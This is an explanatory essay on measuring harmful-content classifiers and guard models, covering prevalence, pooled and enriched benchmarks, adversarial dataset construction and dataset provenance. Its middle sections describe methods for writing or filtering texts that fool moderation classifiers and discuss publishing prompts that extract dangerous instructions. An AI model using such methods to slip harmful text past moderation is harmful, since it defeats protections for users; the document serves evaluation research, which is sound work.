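Even recall and AUC change when the *kind* of example changes, because each is an average over whatever the dataset contains. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested hate-speech classifiers on 240,000 random tweets from a single day in 2022. The classifiers' average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) had a mean of 87.2% on HateCheck (a set of test cases for known weaknesses), 40% on existing academic datasets, and 9.4% on the random tweets.

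Some of that fall is due to the lower prevalence of hateful tweets, because random guessing has an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, which was only 0.7% in the random tweets. The texts also differed. Offensive but not hateful tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language, and made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each sample rated most hateful. In French, which had the fewest offensive tweets per hateful one, Perspective API scored almost as well on random tweets (37.7%) as on academic datasets (40.1%). In English, its score fell from 58.9% to 10.1%. This is consistent with offensive tweets lowering the scores, although the academic datasets also differ between languages.

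### One large dataset in a pool

Pooling several datasets changes the mixture of examples even if nobody alters the datasets themselves. In a pool:

pooled recall = sum over datasets of (dataset's share of the harmful examples) × (recall on that dataset)

The pooled false-positive rate is likewise an average of the datasets' rates, weighted by each dataset's share of the safe examples. If someone pooled the six abusive-language datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compared, the Kaggle collection of Wikipedia comments would supply 77% of the texts. Because relatively few of its comments are abusive, it would have 56% of the weight in recall and 80% in the false-positive rate, which would therefore mostly reflect errors on Wikipedia comments.

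A pooled benchmark with balanced labels can still favor guards that do well on its largest datasets. GuardZoo, a balanced benchmark from *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), combines 32,460 items from nine datasets, and the two largest supply half of them. Suppose one guard classifies 92% of items correctly in those two and 78% in each of the other seven, while a second guard gets 82% and 85%. The first guard scores higher on the pooled items, 85.0% to 83.5%, but lower if every dataset counts equally, 81.1% to 84.3%. Equal weights aren't obviously right either, since they give the smallest dataset, with 632 items, as much influence as the largest, with 9,219. The results for each dataset are more informative than either average.

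### How common harmful texts are

Founta and colleagues estimated in 2018 that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, a figure that Wiegand and colleagues quote. Tonneau and colleagues' more recent figures for hate speech lie in the same range, from 0.2% of tweets in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

For chatbots, the best public evidence comes from collections of conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats, and OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of their messages. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered conversations that users of five chatbots had published as links. The same classifier flagged 2.9%, ranging from 1.3% on Perplexity to 4.0% on Grok. Both samples are unusual. Zhao and colleagues suspect that WildChat's anonymity attracted people with something to hide, and few ShareChat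 users would have published a link to their worst requests.

The measured proportion of harmful examples depends as much on the classifier as on the sample. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of the messages in WildChat. At least one of the two classifiers flagged 10.46%, and both flagged only 3.73%.

A flagged share is also not quite a prevalence, since it includes false alarms and omits missed cases. Rearranging the quantities in the precision formula gives:

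prevalence = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

When a classifier with a recall of 0.90 flags 2.9% of messages, the true prevalence is 3.1% if its false-positive rate is 0.1%, but only 0.5% if that rate is 2.5%. Zhao and colleagues checked some of the messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most really were toxic, so missed cases may be a bigger problem than false positives in WildChat.

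Narrower categories are much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. These messages show distress more than they make harmful requests, but a classifier for them has the same difficulty with precision. The proportion also depends on whether messages, users or dialogues are counted. In a given week, 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found extremely harmful content in 26.78% of dialogues with companion chatbots, but a whole dialogue has many more chances to contain something harmful than a single message does.

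Harmful examples are usually far more prevalent in benchmarks. *SafeRoute* (2025), which presents a way of choosing between guard models, lists test sets that range from 7% harmful (ToxicChat, which came from real users) to 100% (AdvBench). OpenAI's moderation set is 31% harmful, HarmBench 45% and BeaverTails 55%. The proportion can also differ between versions of the same benchmark. XSTest is 17% harmful in *SafeRoute* but 44% in its original form, probably because the later version labels chatbots' replies instead of the prompts.

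### Multiplying failure rates by prevalence

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a simple way to connect the two kinds of prevalence. For each category of harm, they multiply the share of harmful prompts that a chatbot fails to refuse by the category's share of real traffic:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

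Their example takes refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat. The chatbot is Claude 3 Haiku, which is long out of date, so the numbers are useful only as an illustration:

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Unrefused requests per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
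| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

(The paper's main text still has an error here. It puts the refusal rates and products for sexual content and violence in each other's rows, so 0.194 × 0.0079 appears to equal 0.0115 when it is really 0.0015. The appendix has the correct values, which are the ones above.)

The refusal rates for sexual content and violence are only four points apart, but the chatbot would let through nearly ten times as many sexual requests as violent ones. That difference, which a table of refusal rates would not show, is useful to a company deciding where to put its effort.

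However, this result depends on how well the categories match. The benchmark's category is "hate/toxicity", while the 0.14% from WildChat covers only what OpenAI's classifier labeled as hate. The same classifier labeled another 0.70% as harassment. If harassment also belongs in the benchmark's category, the 7 in the table could be as high as 41.

Yu and colleagues say that their method preserves the ranking of models. It does within a category, but not when the categories are added together. On average across the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of requests and Llama 3 8B refused 82.9%. Weighted by prevalence, however, Claude would let through about 2,000 requests per 100,000 messages and Llama about 1,370, because Llama refused more of the sexual requests. Whether that makes Llama safer depends on how bad an erotic story is compared with help for an extremist, which prevalence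 does not measure. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat severity separately.

### Enriched or natural proportions?

The main argument for balanced or enriched test sets is that they contain enough harmful examples to measure recall. Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts. If 500 are harmful and a classifier catches 450 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 87% to 92%. A natural sample of the same size with 1% prevalence would contain about ten harmful texts, and catching nine of them would give an interval of 60% to 98%, which is too wide to be of much use.

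Enrichment also lets a benchmark cover harms that a random sample would probably miss. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* documentation gives this reason for generating test prompts from the company's safety policies.

Balance is less helpful for estimating the false-positive rate, which matters most when harm is rare. If the classifier wrongly flags 25 of the 500 safe texts, the interval for its false-positive rate is 3.4% to 7.3%. With a recall of 0.90, the classifier's precision at 1% prevalence could be anywhere from 11% to 21%. A better test set would keep the 500 harmful texts and add several thousand safe ones.

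The argument for natural proportions is that they show how often models misbehave in practice, including in ways nobody thought to test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, remove identifying details, and have a new model write the next reply. This lets them estimate, before release, how often the new model will misbehave. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Few outsiders can do the same, because the conversations are private.

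*PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting fraudulent websites, includes versions with different proportions of fraudulent sites. The proportion is 24% in the full benchmark and ranges from 0.05% to 5% in the others. Every classifier did worse as fraudulent sites became rarer.

### When reweighting works

A researcher can estimate precision at the real prevalence from an enriched set by measuring recall and the false-positive rate on that set, then putting the real prevalence into the formula for precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor AI models, reports precision in this way. The calculation is correct only if the harmful examples are representative of real harmful texts and the safe examples of real safe ones, because the formula corrects just the proportion of the two classes.

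Suppose 80% of a benchmark's harmful texts are explicit, and a classifier catches 95% of those but only 50% of the implicit ones, for a recall of 86%. Suppose also that half of the safe texts are hard, and the classifier wrongly flags 40% of those and 1% of the rest, for a false-positive rate of 20.5%. At 1% prevalence, the formula gives a precision of 4%. If only 40% of harmful texts in real use are explicit and only 2% of safe ones are hard, recall is 68%, the false-positive rate is 1.8%, and precision at the same prevalence is 28%. The precision estimated from the benchmark was therefore too low by a factor of seven, even after reweighting for prevalence, and the recall was too high.

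The same condition applies to Yu and colleagues' formula. On OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5 gave the desired response 91% of the time. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by the 0.05% of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts gives 45 bad responses per million messages. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so the true number is probably lower.

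*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends measuring the false-positive rate on the service's own harmless traffic and calculating precision for a range of plausible prevalences. A company can also raise the prevalence among the interactions it checks by checking only the riskiest ones. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, raising prevalence from 0.1% to 1% increases precision from 8.3% to 47.6%.

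A company that already runs a classifier can measure its precision directly by having people read a random sample of the texts it flags. Recall is much harder to measure on live traffic because the harmful texts the classifier misses are scattered among millions of safe ones. An enriched test set is therefore most useful for measuring recall, if its harmful examples resemble those on the service.

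## Examples built to defeat a model

Benchmark makers often pick difficult examples by topic or wording. In adversarial construction, they choose or write examples because a particular model gets them wrong. That model is called the adversary model, even though it is the one under attack.

Building examples to defeat a model is attractive when ordinary benchmarks have become too easy. If every classifier scores about 98% on a benchmark, it is hard to tell which is best. A set of examples that one of them got wrong leaves more room for improvement, but scores on that set depend partly on which model the maker attacked.

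### Three methods

In filtering, the dataset maker runs the adversary model on an existing collection and discards most of the examples the model gets right. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did something similar for FalseReject, keeping only safe prompts that at least one chatbot had refused.

People can also write new examples for a model to classify, and keep trying until it makes a mistake. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers wrote offensive messages and earned a point for each one that a classifier marked as safe. They had two tries to earn each point.

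In the third method, a language model writes the examples while a classifier steers it. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them meant to be toxic. For 14,174 of these, a toxicity classifier called HateBERT influenced GPT-3's choice of words, pushing the statements towards ones it would misclassify. Only about 5% of the dataset was therefore built to defeat a classifier, although 98% of the whole dataset contains no slurs or swear words.

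All three methods produce a fixed set of texts, which are adapted to the adversary model and stay the same for every system tested later. In a test with live attackers, the attackers adapt to the system under test, and the result is how often they succeed. A guard model can therefore do well on an adversarial benchmark and still fail against someone who can study its answers.

### Four rounds of hate speech

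*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) provides some of the best evidence for adversarial construction. The researchers trained a classifier on 11 existing datasets with about 469,000 entries, then hired 20 annotators to write texts that it would misclassify. The annotators wrote both hateful texts that might pass as harmless and harmless texts that might look hateful. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on the enlarged data, and the annotators tried to fool it in the next round.

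Four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. About 15,000 are perturbations, which are texts edited slightly to reverse their label. An annotator might turn a hateful sentence into a harmless one by replacing "black people" with "the local council". The annotators made these edits without seeing the classifier's predictions.

The table shows how often the entries in each round fooled the classifier then under attack. It also gives the macro-averaged F1 of the first and fourth classifiers on held-out entries from every round:

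| Round | Entries that fooled the current classifier | F1, first classifier | F1, fourth classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 44.8 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 27.8% | 66.1 | 75.9 |
| 4 | 27.7% | 60.9 | 76.0 |

The classifiers became harder to fool even as the annotators got better at fooling them. The fourth classifier had trained on data from the first three rounds but not the fourth. It still scored 15 points higher than the first classifier on the fourth round's data. Accuracy on HateCheck, the set of test cases for known weaknesses, rose from 60% to 95%. That test was not fully independent, because the annotators had worked from a list of similar weaknesses in the second round.

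The first classifier did worst on round 1, which the annotators had written to defeat it. It scored 10 to 21 points higher on the later rounds, which they had written to defeat its successors, even though those rounds were harder for the other classifiers. Its low score on round 1 is therefore partly a result of the annotators targeting it.

Vidgen and colleagues also ran into the author bias that affects Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Scores in the second round were high when the training and test sets contained work by the same annotators, but fell substantially when some annotators' work appeared only in the test set. About half of each final test set therefore comes from annotators who contributed nothing to the training data.

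### Training on the results

Later studies found that adversarial examples are effective at fixing specific weaknesses. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, built GAHD, a German dataset of 10,996 examples, over four rounds. Their classifier correctly classified 36% of HateCheck's neutral statements about protected groups as not hateful before training on GAHD, and 94% afterwards. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Hatemoji*, used 5,912 adversarial examples to improve detection of hate expressed with emoji, and their classifiers still did well on text without emoji.

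Results on ordinary text are less encouraging. Goldzycher and colleagues found that performance declined slightly on posts and comments from the web. In Dinan and colleagues' experiment, three rounds of adversarial training reduced F1 on Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0, while training on the same number of ordinary offensive messages reduced it only to 82.1.

Two experiments on other language tasks help explain this. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions either with or without a model to fool. After a single round of data collection, models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on 12 other varied datasets.

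Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of collecting examples written to fool a model, and retrained that model after each round. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one statement follows from another. Training on ordinary examples worked better for the first four rounds, but by the end the model trained on adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on a test that experts had written without a model to fool. The study used only ten passages of text, so something as varied as hate speech could need a quite different number of rounds.

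Examples that improve a classifier in training do not necessarily make a good test set, which must also allow fair comparisons between classifiers.

### The adversary scores zero

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each misclassify 100 of the same 1,000 texts, and 40 of those mistakes are on the same texts. A benchmark maker could use either classifier as the adversary and keep only the texts it missed:

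| Texts in the benchmark | Number | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Texts that A missed | 100 | 0% | 60% |
| Texts that B missed | 100 | 60% | 0% |
| Texts that either missed | 160 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The classifiers are equally accurate, but whichever one the maker attacked looks far worse. Using both as adversaries makes the comparison between them fair, but it still favors a third classifier whose mistakes are unrelated to those of A and B. If that classifier made 150 mistakes on the full set, it would get about 24 of the 160 texts wrong and score 85%. This is more than twice the score of A or B, although the third classifier is less accurate than either on the full set.

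Real models make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the distortion. When Goldzycher and colleagues tested two commercial moderation services on GAHD, the texts that both misclassified made up 42% of all their errors, compared with 25% (40 out of 160) in the invented example. Kaushik and colleagues found even more overlap. On questions chosen because BERT had answered them incorrectly, two other models trained on the same data gave exactly the right answer only about 7% of the time, compared with about 74% on ordinary questions.

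Dinan and colleagues' results show the adversary's disadvantage in harmful-content data. Their table of F1 scores for offensive messages includes these four classifiers:

| Classifier | Ordinary offensive messages | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained after round 1 | 83.0 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| Retrained after round 2 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
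| Retrained after round 3 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

The scores of 0.0 result from the collection rules. A message counted in round 2 only if it fooled both the original classifier and the one retrained after round 1. In round 3, it had to fool the original and the one retrained after round 2. On the round 2 messages, the classifier retrained after round 1 scores 0.0 and the one retrained after round 2 scores 64.4. On the round 3 messages, they score 32.1 and 0.0 respectively, so the ranking reverses even though both sets came from the same procedure.

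A model can also have an unfair advantage on a benchmark it helped to build. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports that language models tended to rank themselves first on translation tests that they had both generated and judged. Anyone reading a score should therefore find out what role, if any, the tested model had in building the benchmark.

### How AFLite filters a dataset

The best evidence about filtering comes from AFLite, an algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a test of commonsense reasoning. AFLite removes examples whose labels are easy to predict from the adversary model's internal representation of the text.

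1. Train the adversary model on a small part of the data, then use it to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Divide those examples at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on the numbers and labels in one part, and have it predict the labels in the other.
3. Repeat the division many times. For each example, calculate the share of predictions that were correct, counting only the rounds in which the example was not used for training.
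4. Remove the examples with the highest shares, provided that they are above a chosen threshold.
5. Start again with what is left, and stop when few examples are above the threshold or the dataset has reached its target size.

If the simple classifiers predict an example's label 40 times and get it right 36 times, its share of correct predictions is 0.9, so AFLite could remove it at a threshold of 0.75.

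Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, argue that adversarial filtering removes examples that a model can solve with a shortcut. They applied AFLite to SNLI, a large inference dataset, and cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 182,000. A model's accuracy fell from 92% on the original dataset to 62% on the filtered version, while people still did well. Models trained on the filtered data also did better on several tests designed to expose shortcuts. If a benchmark has a problem like the football words in Waseem and Hovy's tweets, this kind of filter might find it without anyone guessing which words to check.

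In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted AFLite to filter only the test examples. They filtered four language-understanding datasets, two for inference and two with multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary. They then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

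Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly every model. On MNLI, one of the inference datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Multiple-choice scores fell less.

The models' ranking also changed from one adversary to another. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering may unfairly favour some models, or that it may leave examples so difficult that the models are close to guessing. The second would make the ranking unstable even if the filter were fair. With 1,000 examples, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about three points either way, which is enough to reorder many models scoring between 35% and 45%.

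Models did poorly on datasets built to defeat them, and this was not due to chance. When Phang and colleagues filtered a dataset with a model and then tested that same model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. On a separate inference dataset that people had written to fool RoBERTa-large, the model scored well below random guessing.

The filter also favoured disputed examples. Five people had labelled each inference example, and they agreed less on the ones that survived filtering. Agreement fell further as the adversary got stronger. Some of these examples may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled.

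### What carries over to harmful content

None of Phang and colleagues' four datasets was about harm, so their findings need separate consideration.

The penalty for the adversary should carry over, because it comes from selecting examples that the adversary gets wrong. It already appears in the hate-speech and offensive-message experiments, where people wrote the texts by hand. Its size will depend on how many mistakes the models share and on whether the dataset also includes examples that failed to fool the adversary. Vidgen and colleagues' dataset includes such examples, so their first classifier scored 44.8 on its own round rather than zero.

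Annotator disagreement could be an even bigger problem with harmful content, because people often disagree about what counts as harm. In Vidgen and colleagues' dataset, Krippendorff's alpha for the original entries fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4. The share of hateful entries that were implicit or subtle rose from 15% to 29% over the same period, which probably explains part of the fall. Goldzycher and colleagues told their annotators to avoid borderline cases, and agreement stayed high in all the rounds where they measured it. Instructions like these can therefore prevent much of the disagreement, but they also leave out cases that a real moderator would have to decide.

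It is much less clear whether the sharp fall in scores and the unstable rankings would carry over to harm detection, which usually has two labels instead of three. Guard models may also share more or fewer of their mistakes than general language models do. To find out, someone would need to filter a harmful-content dataset with a range of guard models and compare the rankings.

Some of PolyGuard's test items were altered automatically using feedback from models, and Kang and colleagues found that most of the 19 guards they tested were vulnerable to such items. This result doesn't show how the guards' ranking would change with another adversary. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese benchmark on medical ethics, selected in the opposite direction. Out of 3,350 machine-written questions, it kept the 1,935 that at least two of five language models refused to answer. This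 is a reasonable way to remove questions that aren't harmful, but it also removes harmful questions that most models would wrongly answer.

### How wrong labels collect among a model's errors

Selecting the texts a model appears to get wrong also selects mislabeled texts. Suppose 1,000 texts are each labeled harmful or harmless, 2% of the labels are wrong, and a model judges 90% of the texts correctly, whether or not their labels are right. The model will disagree with about 98 correct labels and 18 wrong ones, so about 16% of the selected texts will be mislabeled, compared with 2% of the full set.

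- Of the 980 texts with correct labels, the model misjudges 98. These are real errors.
- Of the 20 texts with wrong labels, the model judges 18 correctly. Because the labels are wrong, the benchmark counts these 18 as errors too.

The model therefore has 116 apparent errors, but 18 of them are errors in the labels. If the dataset's maker kept only those 116 texts, the share of wrong labels would rise from 2% to 15.5%, and a perfect classifier would score just 84.5%.

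For a share *e* of wrong labels and a model that judges a share *a* of texts correctly, the general formula is:

share of apparent errors caused by wrong labels = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*))

The problem gets worse as models improve. If the model judges 98% of the texts correctly, half of its apparent errors are label errors. This could be one reason stronger adversaries left more disputed examples in Phang and colleagues' experiment. The calculation assumes wrong labels are equally common among easy and difficult texts. If annotators make more mistakes on difficult texts, where models also struggle, the share of label errors will be different.

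*HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult exam for language models. After the corrections, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or the official answer had been wrong.

In ToxiGen, steering a text towards a classifier's "safe" verdict can make the text harmless. Hartvigsen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same 125 prompts with and without steering and had people rate the results. The steered statements fooled HateBERT more often, 26.4% of the time compared with 16.8%. But when the prompt called for a toxic statement, people judged only 40.3% of the steered statements to be toxic, compared with 67.7% of the unsteered ones. Labelling statements by their prompts would therefore count many correct "safe" verdicts as errors.

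ToxiGen's human-rated test set is safer to use because three people rated each of its 792 statements. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) tests language models on this set, keeping only statements with clearly low or high ratings. This filtering makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the subtle cases that ToxiGen's makers wanted to include.

### Skills that disappear from the test

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial filtering even when every label is correct. Filtering removes the examples that the adversary model handles well. If that model already has a necessary skill, the filtered benchmark may no longer test it, and a new model could lack the skill without losing points.

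Suppose a benchmark has 500 hateful texts with slurs and 500 without. The adversary catches all of the texts with slurs and 300 of the others. Removing those leaves 200 texts, none with slurs. A new classifier catches 250 of the texts with slurs and 350 of the others, including 120 of the remaining 200. Its recall on the filtered benchmark is 60%, while the adversary's is zero. On the full set, its recall is also 60%, but the adversary's is 80%. A website that switched from the adversary to the new classifier would start missing half of the texts with slurs, which are probably the easiest to catch.

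Bowman and Dahl conclude that adversarial filtering can favor models that are different but not better. They also point out that any imperfect model would fail a benchmark made entirely of its own errors, so that failure alone is weak evidence about the model.

A defender of adversarial sets could reply that nobody should use one on its own, and that ordinary benchmarks already test the easy skills. This is a good answer if people report both scores, but it doesn't help when an adversarial benchmark replaces an older one that has become too easy.

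### "Harder for this model, therefore a better test"

Makers of adversarial benchmarks often present a low score as evidence of quality. Concluding that a test is better because a model scores lower on it requires several assumptions, any of which can be false.

Some of the model's apparent mistakes will be errors in the labels, especially if the model is very accurate. People can check the examples without seeing the model's answer or the original label, but one check may not be enough. For one round of GAHD, Goldzycher and colleagues ran a million newspaper sentences through their classifier, and annotators reviewed 3,227 of those it had flagged as hateful. They agreed with the classifier on 87, but an expert then rejected 40 of those. Further checking can correct mistakes like these, but it cannot produce a single right answer when people reasonably disagree.

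Examples built to defeat one model are often hard for others too. In Phang and colleagues' experiment, filtering lowered scores for most models, with the largest drop for the adversary. Dataset makers can reduce this bias by using several different adversary models and leaving all of them out of the final ranking. They may also need to leave out related models, because Phang and colleagues found the penalty even though the adversary and the tested model had been trained separately from the same starting point. Using several adversaries would also cost more and would not resolve disputed labels.

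An example built to defeat a model should be difficult because its harm is hard to recognise, but a text can also be difficult because it is garbled or because no one would write it. Some of Vidgen and colleagues' annotators produced unrealistic entries while trying to follow their instructions, and others reused a sentence pattern with a different group each time. The researchers banned such patterns and had reviewers flag anything unrealistic. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) describes how grammar errors and implausible answer options undermine the validity of HellaSwag, an adversarially filtered test of commonsense reasoning. Reviewers therefore need to check whether a text is realistic as well as whether its label is correct.

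Bowman and Dahl mainly object to the premise that the examples cover the harm that the benchmark claims to measure. The best reply is to add a companion set of ordinary examples, preferably written by the same people. Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 ordinary offensive messages using nearly the same instructions as for their adversarial ones, but without asking the writers to fool a model. About 18% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with less than 3% in every adversarial round. A classifier that could no longer detect profanity would therefore lose points mainly on the ordinary set. *SoftHateBench* (2026) similarly reports scores for three groups of subtle hateful posts alongside scores for posts from existing collections.

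A test built to defeat a model may become less informative over time. Once the examples are public, later models may train on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that guard models did worse on new prompts, and this is one possible reason. An old adversary's mistakes may also be of little interest. HellaSwag's answer options, for example, came from a 2018 language model that is far behind current ones. Makers can add rounds with newer adversaries, as Vidgen and colleagues did, but scores from different rounds are not directly comparable, so every model also needs to be evaluated on at least one test that stays the same.

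Bowman and Dahl suggest holding occasional competitions in which people try to fool each model, instead of attacking one model and testing the rest on the resulting examples. Models would be compared by how hard it is to find valid examples they get wrong. Every model would then face attacks adapted to it, and ordinary benchmarks would remain in use between competitions. The attackers would need similar skill and equal time with every model, which would make this expensive.

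A set that meets these conditions can still serve the narrower purpose of finding a model's weaknesses. ToxiGen, for example, has helped to show that commercial moderation services flag harmless statements because they mention a group. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that words such as "gay" and "disabled" were among those that contributed most to false alarms on ToxiGen. Examples don't need to be representative to reveal a weakness like this, only to estimate how often it affects users.

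### Publishing the examples

An adversarial dataset contains texts that got past at least one model, so it may help people trying to get similar texts past moderation. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that someone could study their data for this purpose or use it to train a generator of hate speech. They consider both unlikely, partly because the weaknesses were already known and the dataset is too small to train a powerful generator. Hartvigsen and colleagues recognise a similar risk with their generation method but argue that "ignoring this possibility does not make it go away". They released their data and code so that others could improve classifiers.

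These arguments are fairly convincing for hateful sentences that older classifiers missed. They are weaker for prompts that get dangerous instructions from a chatbot in current use, because anyone could copy such a prompt the day it is published. The risk also depends on how many systems the prompt works on, how serious the harm would be, and how quickly developers can fix the weakness.

Benchmark makers can tell the affected developers first and delay publication, or give the full set only to researchers who agree to conditions on its use. They can still publish the scores, a general description of the method and some examples that no longer work. Keeping the test private also makes the examples less likely to end up in training data.

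Keeping the texts secret, however, makes mistakes harder to find. Adversarial sets are especially likely to contain wrong labels and to be unfair to the models they were built to defeat, and outsiders who see only the scores cannot check for either problem. Dataset makers who withhold the texts should therefore let independent reviewers examine the labels and should publicly name the models used as adversaries.

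## Recording where a dataset came from

The provenance of an example is the record of its source, the reason it was selected, any edits, its labels, and the datasets it has passed through. Dataset makers usually condense these records into a description of each source. Outsiders need that description to check for most of the problems that affect scores. For example, Wiegand and colleagues could measure the effect of Waseem and Hovy's 17 search terms only because Waseem and Hovy had published them.

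A dataset's provenance is easily confused with its licence or general description. Suppose a website offers "10,000 English comments about harassment, free for research use". Readers learn the dataset's size, subject and permitted use, but not that 6,000 of the comments came from a search for slurs and that a language model wrote the rest. Anyone who merges datasets also needs to know where the texts came from to work out which licences apply.

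### What gets lost in a merger

Makers often build benchmarks from older datasets, and information can disappear each time.

Labels are the first thing to change, because the older datasets rarely use the same categories. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combines sixteen datasets and counts both hateful and offensive texts as hate, although three of the datasets had labelled them separately. The paper warns that such simplifications may inflate recall on datasets whose definitions were already broad. *LAHM* (2023) converts one dataset's labels according to the group each text targets, and texts about sexual orientation become "sexism". *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) gives a text any label that at least two of the original labellers chose, so a tweet that two out of five people called hateful counts as hateful,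 even though a majority vote would have made it safe.

Each of these choices is defensible, and the researchers reported them. Problems arise when someone copies the merged dataset without the explanation. Keeping the original label in a separate column would prevent them with almost no extra work.

Texts can also become unavailable. *LAHM* reports that most of the tweets in Waseem and Hovy's and Founta's datasets could no longer be downloaded. The remaining tweets may differ from the deleted ones.

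Duplicates are common because different researchers search the same platform with similar keywords. Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (2024), in *MetaHate*, examined more than 60 hate-speech datasets and merged a selection of them. Chapagain (2025), in *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers*, reports that the 36 merged datasets had 1,667,496 entries, of which only 1,226,202 were unique, so more than a quarter were repeats.

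A repeated text counts twice in every score, and its copies may have different labels. It can also cause train-test overlap. When the test set is a random 5% of a merged dataset and a test item has one duplicate, that duplicate has about a 95% chance of being in the training set.

### Tracing GuardEval back to its components

Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *GuardEval*, merged 13 datasets into a collection of 166,488 prompts, many with responses, for training and testing guard models. They published a table with the size and label type of each component, which is more than many makers do. These are five of the 13:

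| Component | Prompts | Label type in the table | One step further back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemo-Safety | 22,486 | Human and AI | Also known as AEGIS2.0 |
| MetaHate | 20,000 | Human | 36 older datasets |
| WildGuard | 20,000 | Human | Several sources, including prompts labelled by GPT-4 |
| HateBase | 10,000 | Human | Ten older datasets |
| CoCoNot | 2,116 | Human | Requests that a chatbot should not simply carry out |

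HateBase is a dataset that three of GuardEval's researchers had helped build for *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), not the online list of slurs with nearly the same name. It contains 236,738 texts, according to *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025). HateBase and MetaHate each combine other datasets, so GuardEval's 13 sources include material from as many as 57 datasets, or fewer if those two share components.

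The data's origin is already hard to trace. Piot and colleagues examined more than 60 datasets for MetaHate but used only some of them, while Machlovi and colleagues write that MetaHate combines more than 60. Their paper also appears to swap the citations for MetaHate and HateBase, so a reader who looks up one finds the other.

WildGuard's labels are a more serious case. GuardEval's table lists them as "Human", but the appendix to *WildGuard* (2024) explains that people wrote 9,491 of the training prompts for older datasets and GPT-4 decided which ones were harmful. The WildGuard researchers also made a test set with human labels, but it is far too small to supply 20,000 prompts. *GLiGuard* contains the same mistake about the training data. Its makers then had GPT-4.1 sort the harmful examples into categories, but they gave it the existing labels and didn't send it the safe examples, so a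 harmful prompt that GPT-4 had wrongly marked safe would have kept that label.

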